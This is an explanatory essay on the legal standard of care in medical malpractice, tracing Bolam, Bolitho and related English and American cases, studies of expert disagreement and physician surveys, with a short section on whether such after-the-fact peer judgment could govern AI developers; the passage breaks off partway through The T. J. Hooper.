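# The Professional Standard of Care: Conduct Judged by Peer Practice After the Fact, and Whether This Can Govern AI

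## What a malpractice court decides

Malpractice is negligence by a professional at work, such as a surgeon operating carelessly or a solicitor missing a deadline. British lawyers usually call it professional or clinical negligence. A person who suffers harm can sue, and the court then compares the professional's conduct with the standard of care, the level of care the law requires in that situation. For most everyday conduct, the standard is what a reasonable person would have done, but for doctors and other skilled practitioners, courts have long looked to what competent members of the profession do. People rely on surgeons and solicitors even though no statute defines safe surgery or sound legal advice. This is relevant to artificial intelligence because nobody has formally defined safe behaviour for it either.

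The modern English standard comes from *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), a claim heard by a judge and jury in the High Court. John Bolam, a salesman suffering from depression, entered Friern Hospital in London in August 1954. A consultant psychiatrist, Dr de Bastarrechea, advised electroconvulsive therapy, which passes an electric current through the brain to cause a fit. He did not tell Bolam that the fit can break bones. Bolam signed a consent form and came through the first session unharmed. On 23 August a senior registrar, Dr Allfrey, gave him the second session without a muscle relaxant. Nobody held Bolam down apart from some support at his chin and shoulders, though male nurses stood on either side in case he fell. The convulsion was no more violent than usual, but it drove the head of each thigh bone through its socket in the pelvis.

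Bolam's lawyers argued that the hospital should have warned him and given him relaxants, or at least restrained him if it gave him none. Both sides agreed that relaxants would have almost eliminated the risk of fracture. The hospital answered that relaxants, which patients received together with an anaesthetic, carried a risk of death. De Bastarrechea put the risk of fracture without them at one in 10,000. He also counted eight deaths after the therapy at Friern, at least five of them in patients who had received relaxants and one in a patient who had not. Death rates can't be calculated from these figures, because the judge's account doesn't say how many treatments of each kind were given. Friern also reserved relaxants for patients with some special weakness, such as arthritis or a recent fracture, so the two groups weren't comparable. The judge offered the figures to the jury only as support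 for a doctor's clinical impression. Other evidence supported Bolam. Six other patients at Friern had suffered a fracture on one side after the same therapy, according to *A responsible body of medical men* (2021), a short history from MDDUS, an organisation that advises and defends doctors. Treatment without relaxants was also already losing favour.

The testimony of his own expert, Dr Randall, did the most damage to Bolam's case on relaxants. Randall had given relaxants to every patient since 1953 and had not seen a fracture with them. But when the judge questioned him, he agreed that a large body of competent doctors took the opposite view, and that he could not call a doctor substandard merely for not using relaxants in August 1954.

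Randall conceded much less on restraint. He said a doctor who used neither relaxants nor a firm hold was foolhardy and fell below the ordinary standard. The hospital's witnesses thought that holding a patient tightly made fractures more likely. Allfrey had learned as a trainee that a rigid stick is more likely to break when someone grips both ends than when one end can swing. Friern had left patients' limbs free since the end of 1951, and doctors from Netherne and Banstead hospitals testified that they did the same. So on this point the jury heard a distinguished psychiatrist condemn what Allfrey had done, and had to decide whether Allfrey's practice was substandard or Randall only preferred his own.

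Lawyers remember the case for Mr Justice McNair's direction to the jury. He said that ordinary cases are judged by the standard of the man in the street. That man has no special skill, so skilled work is compared with that of the ordinary competent practitioner, who need not be the best in the field. A doctor is therefore not negligent if he follows "a practice accepted as proper by a responsible body of medical men" with the relevant skill, even if another body of doctors disagrees. This is the Bolam test. A sincere belief without reasonable grounds is no defence, and a doctor may not keep using an outdated technique against substantially the whole of informed opinion. The jurors did not have to decide which practice was better, and they were to judge Allfrey by the state of knowledge in August 1954. They found the hospital not negligent, and Bolam received no damages.

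### The Scottish forerunner, and the reasons for deference

McNair drew on a Scottish decision from two years earlier, *Hunter v Hanley* (1955). A hypodermic needle had broken while a doctor was using it, and the injured patient challenged the trial judge's direction on accepted practice. Lord President Clyde, Scotland's most senior judge, held that there is ample room for honest differences of opinion in diagnosis and treatment, and that a claimant has to prove a failure that "no doctor of ordinary skill would be guilty of, if acting with ordinary care". According to the law firm MFMac (2020), the claimant must therefore show that a usual and normal practice existed, that the doctor did not adopt it, and that no professional of ordinary skill taking ordinary care would have done what the doctor did instead. A doctor does not lose the case merely by departing from the usual practice, and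 a claimant who cannot say what that practice was fails to meet the first requirement. In a 2022 opinion about a radiologist's reading of scans, the Court of Session remarked that the claimant had not alleged any normal practice.

McNair saw little difference in meaning between Clyde's wording and his own, though Clyde emphasized what a claimant must prove and McNair emphasized what clears a doctor. The UK Supreme Court treated the two as one test in *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), and confirmed that it still governs diagnosis and treatment.

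Judges had practical reasons for leaving so much to the profession. Lay jurors can judge whether a driver took a bend too fast, because most of them know roads and cars. Bolam's jurors could not tell from their own experience whether a nurse lying across a convulsing patient prevents fractures or causes them. Treatment can also go wrong when doctors are careful. One doctor told the court that he had seen a single fracture of Bolam's kind in 50,000 cases and a quarter of a million treatments, so the injury alone was very weak evidence of whether Allfrey had been skilful. McNair closed with a passage from a 1954 Court of Appeal judgment, *Roe v Ministry of Health*, in which Lord Justice Denning had refused compensation to two men paralysed by a contaminated anaesthetic. Denning worried that if hospitals had to pay for everything that went wrong, doctors would come to think more of their own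 safety than of their patients. Hugh Johnson, a solicitor in the field, says that lawyers have to explain to people who sue that their treatment may not have been good, but was not so bad that no responsible doctors would support it.

Not everyone accepts that these reasons justify so much deference. *The Rise of “The Bolam Test”* (1995), an article in the *Singapore Journal of Legal Studies*, traced the standard through more than a century of cases and concluded that courts should again decide what a doctor owes a patient. Legal scholars also disagree about why professions receive this deference when other skilled trades do not, which matters for any proposal to extend it to software companies.

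### Four things to prove

To succeed in negligence, the claimant must prove four elements: the defendant owed a duty of care, the defendant breached it by falling below the standard, the breach caused the injury, and there was real damage. Lawyers sometimes count these differently. Viscount Simonds listed three in *Woods v Duncan* (1946) because he was speaking of a person whose injury was not in doubt. The standard of proof is the balance of probability, which means a chance of more than 50 per cent.

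In most medical cases duty is easy to establish, as MDDUS notes in its guide to Scottish claims, and a hospital plainly owes care to a patient in its treatment room. Damage was just as plain in Bolam's case, and the parties fought mainly over breach. Causation came up over the missing warning. To win on that point, Bolam had to show that he would have refused the treatment if de Bastarrechea had told him of a one in 10,000 risk, which was not a question of medical opinion. Nobody asked him whether he would have refused, and McNair told the jury that any answer would be speculation.

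Causation can defeat a claimant even when the evidence is complete. The UK Supreme Court recounts the later case of a Mrs Duce, who suffered permanent nerve pain after a hysterectomy and complained that nobody had warned her of it. She had insisted on the operation and said that she would not consider other treatment, and the trial judge found that she would have gone ahead in any event. The warning would have changed nothing, so its absence had caused nothing. (Bolam's complaint about the warning would meet a different standard of care today. Since *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* in 2015, a doctor has had to tell patients of any material risk, whatever other doctors do.)

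Allfrey's duty to give Bolam competent care was clear before he switched on the machine, but what that duty required, with this patient and this machine, was not. McNair told the jurors that even in 1957 they might think there was no settled technique on which all competent doctors agreed. Allfrey had to wait two and a half years to learn whether leaving the patient's limbs free had been good enough. The verdict established only that Friern's practice was within the acceptable range in 1954, not which technique other psychiatrists should use.

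### Rules, open standards and the time of decision

Legal theorists distinguish rules from open standards. A rule fixes beforehand what the law allows. Under a speed limit of 65 miles an hour, for example, a driver going 66 has broken the law whatever the weather. An open standard, such as a law that tells drivers to go no faster than is reasonable, leaves the content for later, so someone has to consider the fog, the traffic and the state of the road to decide whether a particular driver obeyed it. The corresponding terms for timing are ex ante, before the conduct or the harm, and ex post, after it. A driving test is an ex ante check on a motorist, while a court hearing about a crash is an ex post one.

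*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares the two by their costs. Rules usually cost more to create, because someone has to work out their content in advance. Standards cost more to use, because people who want to comply must guess what a court will later say, and each court must work out the content afresh. People also follow rules more closely, if they can find out cheaply how a rule applies to them. The paper treats this comparison as separate from whether a law is simple or complicated. The Bolam test illustrates why, since it takes one sentence to state and took several days of expert evidence to apply.

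If a British authority had required relaxants for every patient in 1954, Allfrey would have known what to do, and Bolam would very probably have avoided his injuries. But the rule would also have exposed every other patient to the danger of the relaxant, including those for whom that danger was greater than the danger of going without it. The authority would also have had to choose between schools of thought that leading psychiatrists could not reconcile. Techniques were changing quickly too. Friern gave up manual restraint at the end of 1951 and Randall adopted routine relaxants in 1953, so a rule from 1950 might have required something that both had since abandoned. This is the usual argument for an open standard, and it is strong wherever practice is still changing. The disadvantage is that an open standard gives little guidance to the person acting, and the person harmed learns what it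 required only after the injury.

Besides applying open standards, professions settle a good deal in advance, mostly about who may practise and with what. A doctor has to go through medical school and supervised posts, which is how Allfrey learned from seniors at two hospitals to leave the limbs free. Doctors also need a licence, and the General Medical Council has regulated them in Britain since 1858 and can strike them off. A regulator now examines the evidence of safety and effect before a manufacturer may sell a new drug, although Britain had no general system of this kind until the Medicines Act of 1968. Surgeons do not need a similar licence for a new operation. None of these checks determines how to treat a particular patient. Approval of a relaxant makes it available, but the doctor judges whether to give it to a depressed man of Bolam's age with healthy bones, and a court may review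 that judgment if the treatment goes badly.

### From surgeons to AI

Society lets surgeons cut people open without a formal definition of safe surgery. It controls who may practice, lets competent practitioners develop their methods, and lets courts judge particular cases afterward with the help of other practitioners. The standard improves as the field does, and nobody has to write it all down first. The argument from professions to AI is that if this is good enough for surgery, the lack of a formal definition of a safe AI system is no reason by itself to think that AI cannot be governed or trusted. Courts could ask of an AI developer, or of an AI system, what they asked of Allfrey.

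Whether this standard can govern AI depends partly on how many of the profession's other safeguards would also apply. Courts settle the details of a surgeon's standard of care afterwards, but surgeons need years of training and a revocable licence before they can operate. Surgery therefore doesn't show that judgment after the fact is sufficient by itself. The evidence in Bolam's case also rested on a long record of similar treatments, most of which had gone well.

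A more serious doubt is that malpractice law acts after the harm. If the jury had found for Bolam, he would have received money, which would not have restored his hips but would still have helped him. Some harms leave nothing to repair and nobody to compensate, and others so far exceed the defendant's means that a verdict would have little practical effect. Learning from failures also requires that people survive them. The method is therefore weakest where the harm would be greatest, though whether AI could do harm on that scale is disputed.

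How far the argument holds depends on each step of the court's judgment. The court must first establish who the defendant's peers are and what they would have done. It must then decide whether their common practice is good enough, since under *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997) a judge may in rare cases reject expert opinion that does not withstand logical analysis. It must judge the decision on what the defendant could have known at the time, even though the court knows the outcome. After the verdict, other practitioners may or may not change their practice. Each step has a counterpart for AI: who counts as a peer of a company that trains the most capable models, who is responsible when a doctor acts on a system's bad advice, what a court can do about a harm that no one can undo or pay for, and whether anyone can apply a standard of care before the harm happens.

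## Finding out what competent peers would have done

Before a court can compare a professional with competent peers, it has to decide who those peers are. This was easy in Bolam's case, because both sides called psychiatrists with first-hand experience of electroconvulsive therapy. In other cases the choice of peers can nearly determine the outcome, because a family doctor, a cardiologist and a professor of cardiology might each respond differently to the same chest pain.

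### Choosing the comparator

Courts start from the work that the defendant took on. They compare a family doctor with other family doctors, even if a cardiologist would have recognised the heart attack sooner. But a family doctor who treats the heart himself when he should have referred the patient has taken on a cardiologist's work, and can't expect to be compared with other family doctors.

Experience is harder to deal with, because every doctor starts without it. The leading English case is *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority*, which the Court of Appeal decided in 1986. Martin Wilsher was born almost three months early and needed extra oxygen. A junior doctor put a catheter into a vein instead of an artery, so the monitor gave low readings and the staff gave the baby too much oxygen. A registrar who checked the X-ray missed the mistake. Martin became nearly blind. The health authority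 argued that the law should expect less of a doctor who was still learning, but two of the three judges disagreed. Lord Justice Mustill held that anyone who fills a post in a specialised unit must show the skill that the post requires. Otherwise a patient's rights would depend on which doctor was on duty.

Sir Nicolas Browne-Wilkinson dissented on this. He thought it unfair to blame a young doctor for lacking experience that he could only get by doing the job, and would sooner have blamed the hospital for putting him there. The junior doctor escaped liability in any case, since he had asked the registrar to check his work, and the court found only the registrar negligent. (The House of Lords later ordered a new trial on whether the oxygen had caused the blindness.)

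American courts also limited the comparison by geography. In *Small v. Howard* (1880), the highest court of Massachusetts considered a doctor in a town of about 2,500 people who had treated a badly cut wrist. It held him only to the skill of doctors in similar small places, since a country doctor had little chance to watch difficult surgery or work in a large hospital. This locality rule, as it became known, made cases hard for patients to prove, because they had to find a witness from the same town or one like it, and doctors were reluctant to testify against their neighbours. A few careless doctors in a remote place could also set their own standard.

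Massachusetts abandoned the locality rule in *Brune v. Belinkoff* (1968). An anaesthetist in New Bedford had given a patient eight milligrams of a spinal anaesthetic, which was normal there, while doctors in Boston, about fifty miles away, used five or less. By then doctors across the country read the same journals and sat the same specialist examinations, so the court saw little reason for two standards. It still allowed juries to consider the resources available to the doctor, so they need not fault a rural doctor for lacking a city hospital's equipment.

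Rhode Island also dropped the locality rule, in *Sheeley v. Memorial Hospital* (1998). The patient's expert on childbirth was a clinical professor from Syracuse, New York. According to the torts casebook on Open Casebook, he had delivered about 4,000 babies but had retired from obstetrics in 1975. The trial judge excluded him because the defendant was a trainee in family medicine, a different field, but the state's supreme court let him testify. A few states keep some version of the locality rule. North Carolina compares doctors with others in "the same or similar communities", under a statute which, as Professor Byrd explains, followed the malpractice insurance crisis of the 1970s. The economist Michael Frakes later used the states' rule changes to measure whether the law alters what doctors do.

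### Proving what peers do

In England each side in a medical claim usually instructs its own expert, but the expert's first duty is to the court. The opposing experts normally confer before the trial and write down where they agree. A judge then decides alone, because juries like the one in Bolam have almost disappeared from English negligence cases. In one case, a Mr Shally sued after a spinal operation at Charing Cross Hospital left him paraplegic at 42. A deputy judge of the High Court (2023) heard the case alone over four days in March 2023 and gave a written judgment on liability two months later.

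American claims that go to trial are usually heard by a jury, but many end before then. About half the states require some form of certificate of merit. In Pennsylvania, for example, the claimant's lawyer must certify within 60 days of filing the complaint that a suitable licensed professional has stated in writing that the care probably fell short of the standard. This requirement removes some hopeless claims, but it also means the claimant needs a willing and independent peer almost from the start. Finding one would be difficult in frontier AI, where a handful of companies employ most of the people with relevant experience.

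A judge may also keep an expert's opinion from the jury. In *Frye v. United States* (1923), a federal appeals court excluded evidence from an early lie detector because the technique had not gained general acceptance among scientists, and some states still apply that test. Federal courts and most states now follow *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), in which the Supreme Court told trial judges to examine the reliability of an expert's method, including whether it has been tested and peer reviewed, how often it produces errors and whether the field accepts it.

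These questions suit a scientist who testifies that a drug causes birth defects. They are less useful for an obstetrician who testifies about what other obstetricians do, because that knowledge comes from a career spent among colleagues. Wisconsin, which uses the *Daubert* approach, faced this problem in *Seifert v. Balink* (2017), where an obstetrician testified largely from experience about a difficult birth. The state's supreme court upheld the use of his testimony. *Modernizing the Medical Malpractice Standard of Care* (Peters, 2024) quotes the reasoning in the case that care which other doctors customarily provide "need not be scientifically tested or proven effective".

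So the admission tests do little to check the most important claim here, which is how common the defendant's practice is. Peters says that experts often do not know what fraction of doctors would have acted as the defendant did, and could not hope to know. Many trial courts avoid the problem by letting experts say whether the care was "acceptable" without asking how many doctors provide it. The patients in these cases also differ from one another, so there may be no usual practice to report.

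Lawyers make this worse by choosing whom the jury hears. *An Alternative Method of Determining Standard of Care in Alleged Cases of Malpractice* (Graber, Hartz and colleagues, 2005) describes lawyers interviewing several doctors before finding one who supports their client, and then coaching that doctor's testimony. An honest expert can also be wrong about which views are mainstream. In an earlier study cited in that paper, 64 per cent of community doctors with unorthodox views of medical practice thought their views were mainstream. Medical societies could discipline members who give misleading testimony, and *Legal and evidenced-based definitions of standard of care* (Epstein, 2018) examines what the legal definitions imply for societies that write such rules. But a society would have to tell an improper opinion from an unusual one, which Graber and colleagues consider hard.

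Clinical guidelines set out what a professional body thinks doctors should do. Courts in both countries generally admit them as evidence without treating them as decisive. Graber and colleagues point out that guidelines often conflict, or are too general to settle a specific case. In a Pennsylvania case about a missed breast cancer, the patient relied on the American Cancer Society, which recommended a yearly mammogram for women over fifty. The doctor relied on the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists, which recommended only that these women have one "regularly". The court took the difference as proof of two respectable schools of thought. Peters cites studies in which nearly half of physicians did not follow guidelines, so guidelines are also weak evidence of what doctors actually do.

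### How many peers are enough

Under the Bolam test a doctor needs the support of a responsible body of opinion, and McNair did not say how large that body must be. The Court of Appeal considered the question in *De Freitas v O'Brien* (1995). A spinal surgeon had operated a second time on a woman with severe pain to see whether something was pressing on a nerve root, although neither the examination nor the imaging clearly showed that it was. According to Casemine's summary, she argued that the surgeon's experts spoke for a very small and unrepresentative group. The court answered that the group's standing and expertise matter, whatever its size. Accounts of the case usually put the group at eleven spinal surgeons, out of more than a thousand orthopaedic surgeons and neurosurgeons. The trial judge had also found that the surgeon falsified his operation notes and lied about them under oath,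 but neither court thought this made the decision to operate negligent.

Much depended on which surgeons counted as peers. One question in the headnote to the Court of Appeal's *De Freitas v O'Brien and Connolly* (1995) is whether spinal surgery had become a sub-speciality with its own standards. Eleven surgeons are a small minority of a thousand, but they may be most of a tiny field. There is a good argument for listening to them, because general surgeons see few such patients and tend to refer them on. But people who specialise in an operation are not neutral about when to perform it. Peters cites research in which cardiologists who carry out invasive procedures recommended them far more often than cardiologists who do not.

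Pennsylvania courts have required more than this. In *Jones v. Chidester* (1992), Billy Jones had suffered nerve damage after a surgeon used a tourniquet during an operation on his leg, and the experts disagreed over whether the technique was acceptable. The trial judge told the jurors to clear the surgeon if a "reputable and respected" body of experts supported him, and they cleared him. The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania ordered a new trial. Support from a second school of thought is a complete defence, so the court did not want a small minority to be enough to establish it. The surgeon's practice needed the support of "a considerable number" of recognised and respected professionals in his field, though not of a majority.

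The judges refused to say how many doctors make a considerable number. They put the burden of proof on the doctor, who can meet it by calling an expert to give factual reasons for believing that enough colleagues agree. The jury then decides whether the second school exists. Justice Zappala agreed with the test but strongly objected to leaving this question to the jury, because he thought a judge should decide it as a matter of law.

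In *Gala v. Hamilton*, published by FindLaw, the same court ruled that an expert does not need medical literature to show that a second school of thought exists. Two surgeons had removed a tumour from a patient's neck under local anaesthetic, and no publication discussed which anaesthetic to use for that kind of tumour on that nerve. One surgeon told the jury that he did about a fifth of his neck operations this way, and an expert said he had often done the same, which the court held was enough. The court contrasted this with the case of a dentist who had injected alcohol near a nerve to treat a painful socket. A 1975 textbook supported him, but neither of his experts had ever given the injection for that purpose, so he could not show that a second school existed.

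Suppose a surgeon operates without ordering a scan and the patient is injured. A researcher then asks 200 randomly chosen specialists what they would have done, and 30 of them, or 15 per cent, say they would also have operated without the scan. In an English court the surgeon would probably win. The 30 are a much larger share of the field than the group in *De Freitas*, so the patient would have to show that they are not responsible practitioners, or that their reasoning does not withstand logical analysis. In Pennsylvania the outcome is uncertain, because one jury could see 15 per cent as a considerable number and another could see it as a small minority, and the surgeon would bear the burden of proof. If the test were what most peers would have done, the surgeon would lose, because 170 of the 200 would have acted differently. Sampling error would not change that result, since with a random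 sample of this size the true share very probably lies between 10 and 20 per cent.

The wording of the question could change these results. The researcher asked what the specialists would have done, but the Bolam test also counts doctors who accept a practice while preferring another, as Dr Randall did with relaxants. If another 100 of the 200 specialists would order the scan themselves but think it reasonable not to, 130 would support the surgeon.

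A jury can't easily tell from partisan testimony whether a profession is evenly split or mostly against the surgeon. If 15 per cent of specialists would support him, and his lawyer approaches ten at random, the chance of finding at least one supporter is 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80 per cent. The patient's lawyer would find an opponent even more easily. The jury would then hear one expert on each side, as it would if the profession were evenly split.

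### How far experts agree with each other

Hired experts might disagree only because the parties selected them. Karen Posner, Robert Caplan and Frederick Cheney tested this in *Variation in Expert Opinion in Medical Malpractice Review* (1996). They gave 103 malpractice claims about anaesthesia to 30 anaesthesiologists who had no stake in them, and two reviewers judged each claim independently. Both reviewers agreed in 62 per cent of the claims, finding the care appropriate in 27 per cent and less than appropriate in 35 per cent. Kappa, a statistic that corrects for chance agreement, was 0.37, on a scale where 0 means reviewers agree no more often than chance predicts and 1 means they always agree.

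The effect of such disagreement depends on the legal test. If a doctor needs only some responsible support, at least one of the two reviewers might have provided it in up to 65 per cent of these claims. Under a majority test, the claims that divided the reviewers would have needed more reviewers. These cases had all led to claims, so reviewers would probably agree more often about routine care.

An earlier study had more encouraging results. In *Peer reviewer agreement for major anesthetic mishaps* (1988), 42 anaesthesiologists assessed 48 reports from a national database, and they agreed on whether care was appropriate more often than chance would explain. The reviewers' type of practice and years of experience made no apparent difference. But the abstract gives a probability value of less than 0.0001, which shows that the agreement was unlikely to be due to chance but doesn't measure how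 strong it was. With a group this large, even fairly modest agreement can produce a value that low.

The largest of these studies, *Identifying adverse events caused by medical care* (Localio et al., 1996), examined whether physicians agreed on when medical care had caused a bad outcome. It analysed 7,533 pairs of reviews by 127 physicians, who worked independently on records from 51 hospitals and other inpatient facilities in New York State. The two physicians disagreed sharply in about 13 per cent of cases, and agreed that care had caused the harm in only about 10 per cent.

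Rodney Hayward and Timothy Hofer found a similar problem in *Estimating Hospital Deaths Due to Medical Errors* (2001). Fourteen trained internists made 383 reviews of 111 deaths at seven American veterans' hospitals, judging whether better care could have prevented each death. They rated almost 23 per cent of the deaths as at least possibly preventable, but the reliability of the ratings was only 0.34 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Neither of these two studies measured disagreement over the standard of care itself, but both are relevant to a malpractice trial because the claimant must also prove causation, usually through the same kind of witness.

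### Asking the practitioners

If individual experts do not know what their colleagues do, a court could ask the colleagues. Cramm, Hartz and Green (2002) argued for this in *Ascertaining Customary Care in Malpractice Cases*, and Hartz led a trial of the method at the University of Iowa. His team condensed real malpractice cases into one-page summaries and sent them to doctors in the state. *Physician surveys could be used in malpractice cases* (Relias Media) reported that 219 of 350 community family physicians replied without payment, about twice the rate Hartz had expected. In three closed cases, 47, 78 and 88 per cent of the family physicians would have decided differently from the defendant about referring the patient. In each case, at least 65 per cent disagreed with one of the experts who had testified.

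That last figure is good evidence that juries had heard unrepresentative views. The others show that much still depends on the legal test. In the three cases, 53, 22 and 12 per cent of respondents would not have decided differently from the defendant. Only the first defendant could pass a majority test, but all three would have a reasonable chance of a defence in England.

Graber and colleagues then used the method in a live case, after a patient's lawyer read about it in a trade journal and paid for a survey. A 35-year-old woman had gone to hospital with severe abdominal pain, and her doctor treated her for gastroenteritis and constipation. She died of a perforated ulcer. The researchers wrote a summary that stopped a few hours before her death and sent it to 20 doctors chosen at random from 234 internists and family physicians in Iowa's smaller communities. Eighteen replied, for $50 each,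 and 16 rated the care below standard, as did all 16 academic physicians who took part. At the first hearing the defence asked to mediate a settlement. The patient's lawyer thought the strength of the survey had influenced this, but one lawyer's impression can't establish that it did.

All 18 community doctors would have ordered a scan or a surgical consultation, and the defendant had ordered neither. Two nevertheless rated the care as acceptable, for different reasons. One suspected diverticulosis, while the other gave the care the highest possible score and would have sent the patient to a psychiatrist for pain management. It would be hard to call these two a school of thought, though a lawyer could call them an 11 per cent minority. Surveys that only count votes would not show that their reasons differed, which is a reason to ask respondents to explain their answers.

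At least where the mistakes were clear, the Iowa results are fairly reassuring about a common objection from patients' lawyers, that doctors will protect one another. The sample size is a more serious problem. If 15 per cent of all doctors followed the defendant's practice, a survey of 18 would miss every one of them about one time in twenty. If the doctors who followed it were as small a group as the one in *De Freitas*, the survey would usually miss them all. Answers on paper may also differ from practice, because a doctor who orders a scan on a questionnaire spends no money and keeps no other patient waiting for a bed.

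Graber and colleagues accept that a survey can't show whether a surgeon's hand slipped, and is difficult to use when the two sides dispute the facts. They also expect lawyers to hesitate to use surveys because lawyers cannot control the results. A lawyer who commissioned a survey privately could withhold an unfavourable result, which would bring back the selection that makes hired experts unreliable. A court could prevent this by ordering the survey itself or having both sides agree on the summary and the questions beforehand. Courts have admitted surveys in other areas of law when the method was sound, but when Graber and colleagues wrote, the status of surveys in malpractice cases was unsettled and they could not replace expert testimony.

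## Deciding whether common practice is good enough

Even with a perfect survey of how many doctors do what the defendant did, a court would still have to decide how much that should count. Some courts treat the practice of competent peers as the standard itself, so proving the practice decides the case. English courts defer to peer practice in medical cases unless the reasoning behind it is illogical. In ordinary negligence cases, and in a growing number of American medical cases, common practice is only evidence of reasonable care, so a judge or jury may conclude that a whole profession has been careless.

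### Peer practice as the standard itself

American textbooks of the twentieth century described the law as most deferential to doctors. Peters quotes the leading treatise on torts, which said doctors had the privilege of "setting their own legal standards of conduct, merely by adopting their own practices". Around 1900 American courts had held doctors to the same ordinary care as everyone else, and Peters connects the later change with the profession's rising social status. Some states still judge doctors by customary practice. In 2018 Nebraska's supreme court defined the standard of care by the customary practices of reasonable and prudent physicians.

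Under this rule, custom can count against a doctor as well as protect him. A surgeon who adopts a better technique before his colleagues has departed from the standard and may lose a malpractice suit if the patient is harmed. The Bolam test gives innovators more protection, because they need only the support of a responsible body of medical opinion, but it also protects doctors whose methods most of the profession has abandoned.

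Later English judges paid less attention to McNair's condition that the supporting opinion must be responsible. In *Maynard v West Midlands Regional Health Authority*, reported in 1984, two consultants thought a patient probably had tuberculosis but could not rule out Hodgkin's disease, a cancer. They ordered exploratory chest surgery before her tuberculosis test result came back, and the surgery damaged a nerve to her vocal cords. The trial judge preferred the expert who thought they should have waited. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held that a judge's preference for one distinguished body of opinion over another does not prove negligence. After this ruling, defendants seemed almost safe from liability if a distinguished expert supported them.

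### Bolitho and the test of logic

Patrick Bolitho was two years old in January 1984, when his parents took him back to St Bartholomew's Hospital in London, a day after it had discharged him following treatment for croup. The staff assigned a nurse to watch him. At about 12.40 the next afternoon he turned white and struggled to breathe, and the ward sister was worried enough to call the senior paediatric registrar, Dr Horn, directly. Horn said she would come but did not. Patrick soon recovered his colour, but at two o'clock he had a similar attack. Horn was in a clinic and had asked a junior colleague to go instead, but the colleague's bleep had flat batteries, according to the barrister Martin Spencer's *Bolitho V. City and Hackney Health Authority* (1998). At half past two Patrick stopped breathing and his heart stopped. Staff revived him after nine or ten minutes, but he had catastrophic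 brain damage and later died.

The health authority admitted that Horn should have come or sent someone, but denied that this would have made any difference. Only intubation, which means putting a tube into the windpipe to keep it open, would have prevented the cardiac arrest. Horn said that she would not have intubated Patrick, and the trial judge, Mr Justice Hutchison, believed her. But a doctor can't escape liability for one careless mistake by saying that she would then have made another, so Hutchison had to decide whether a competent doctor at the bedside could have chosen not to intubate Patrick.

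Hutchison heard eight experts. The five called by Patrick's lawyers said any competent doctor would have intubated, at least after the second attack. The three defence experts said the nurses' descriptions did not fit a child sliding into respiratory failure. Hutchison admitted that, as a layman, he found the argument for intubation appealing: Patrick had already had two frightening attacks, a third was foreseeable, and the tube was the safe option. But he thought accepting this argument would mean replacing the doctors' views with his own. The main defence expert, Dr Dinwiddie of the Hospital for Sick Children at Great Ormond Street, had impressed him, and he dismissed the claim.

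The House of Lords upheld his decision in 1997, but Lord Browne-Wilkinson used the case to restate the law. A court does not have to clear a doctor merely because distinguished experts support him. The judge must be satisfied that the experts weighed the risks against the benefits and reached a defensible conclusion. In very rare cases, where their opinion is "not capable of withstanding logical analysis", the judge may hold that it is neither reasonable nor responsible. Browne-Wilkinson held that this was not such a case. Intubation would have meant anaesthetising and ventilating a small child, which has its own dangers, so Dinwiddie could logically prefer what he believed to be a small risk of collapse.

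Browne-Wilkinson relied partly on *Hucks v Cole*, a 1968 Court of Appeal decision that went unreported until 1993. A doctor knew that a patient's septic spots contained organisms that could cause septicaemia, but did not give her penicillin. Several distinguished doctors testified that they would have done the same. The court nevertheless upheld a finding of negligence. Lord Justice Sachs said that when doctors knowingly leave patients exposed to grave danger, a court must examine their reasons anxiously, especially if they could avoid the risk easily and cheaply. Penicillin was a much easier and cheaper precaution than intubation.

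*Bolitho* disappointed people who had hoped that the Lords would abandon the Bolam test. *The Bolam Test Lives On* (1998), a comment in the *Singapore Journal of Legal Studies*, argued that Hutchison would have been relying on the evidence of five medical experts, not a layman's hunch, and that trial judges choose between competing witnesses in every other kind of case. This is a fair criticism of *Maynard* too. But letting judges choose in this way would make a doctor liable whenever a judge found the other side's experts more persuasive, which McNair had tried to prevent.

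Spencer had a narrower objection. Horn never examined Patrick, so nobody could know whether she would have found something that would have convinced her, or any other doctor, to intubate. Spencer suggested that courts should assume such unknown facts in the patient's favour, as they do against a party who destroys evidence. In an old English case, for example, a jeweller refused to return a stone that a chimney sweep had found, and the judge told the jury to value it as a jewel of the finest quality. Spencer's proposal would leave the Bolam test in place but stop a doctor from benefiting from uncertainty that her own negligence had created.

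### How rarely judges have used Bolitho

Since 1997, judges have occasionally rejected the opinions of defence experts. In *Marriott v West Midlands Regional Health Authority* (1999), a family doctor left a man at home although his condition was getting worse after a head injury. Experts defended the decision because the chance of bleeding inside the skull was very small. The trial judge thought the only prudent course was to send him back to hospital, where tests were readily available, because the consequences of being wrong were disastrous. The Court of Appeal agreed. In *Penney v East Kent Health Authority* (2000), screeners had reported cervical smears as negative although the slides showed abnormalities. The judge found it illogical to call a slide negative when the screener could not rule out that the cells were pre-cancerous.

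*Trumping Bolam* (Mulheron, 2010) reviews cases like these and gives several more. In one, a hospital discharged a man who had chest pain and several risk factors for heart disease and could not tolerate an exercise test. In another, staff did not examine a pregnant woman internally because they feared infection, and her child was starved of oxygen during birth. In both, the judge rejected the defence's reasoning. But Mulheron also lists fourteen decisions, one of them from Singapore, in which judges accepted that the treatment rested on a comparison of risks and benefits, and found no breach.

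These examples can't show how often courts reject common practice, because they include only claims that reached a judgment, and a hospital with weak expert support has good reason to settle. It is also hard to decide which cases count. The judge in the chest pain case said that the hospital was negligent whether or not the Bolam test applied, and *Penney* was partly a dispute about what the slides showed. Still, the pattern fits Browne-Wilkinson's prediction that such cases would be rare. Judges have mostly intervened where an obvious precaution was available and the defence had little argument against it. In *Burne v A* (2006) the Court of Appeal also insisted on a fair procedure. It ordered a new trial because the judge had condemned a family doctor's way of questioning a mother about her sick child when nobody had asked the medical experts whether their view was logical.

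### When a whole trade is careless

American courts reached a stricter position much earlier, in *The T. J. Hooper* (1932), decided by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York. Two tugs were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a storm sank two of the barges off New Jersey. The tugs' captains had not heard the storm warnings because their radios, which were their personal property, were not working. Petersen's brief of *The T.J. Hooper* describes how four other tugs in the area heard the warnings and anchored safely in Delaware. The cargo owners argued that the two tugs had been unfit for the voyage without reliable radios.

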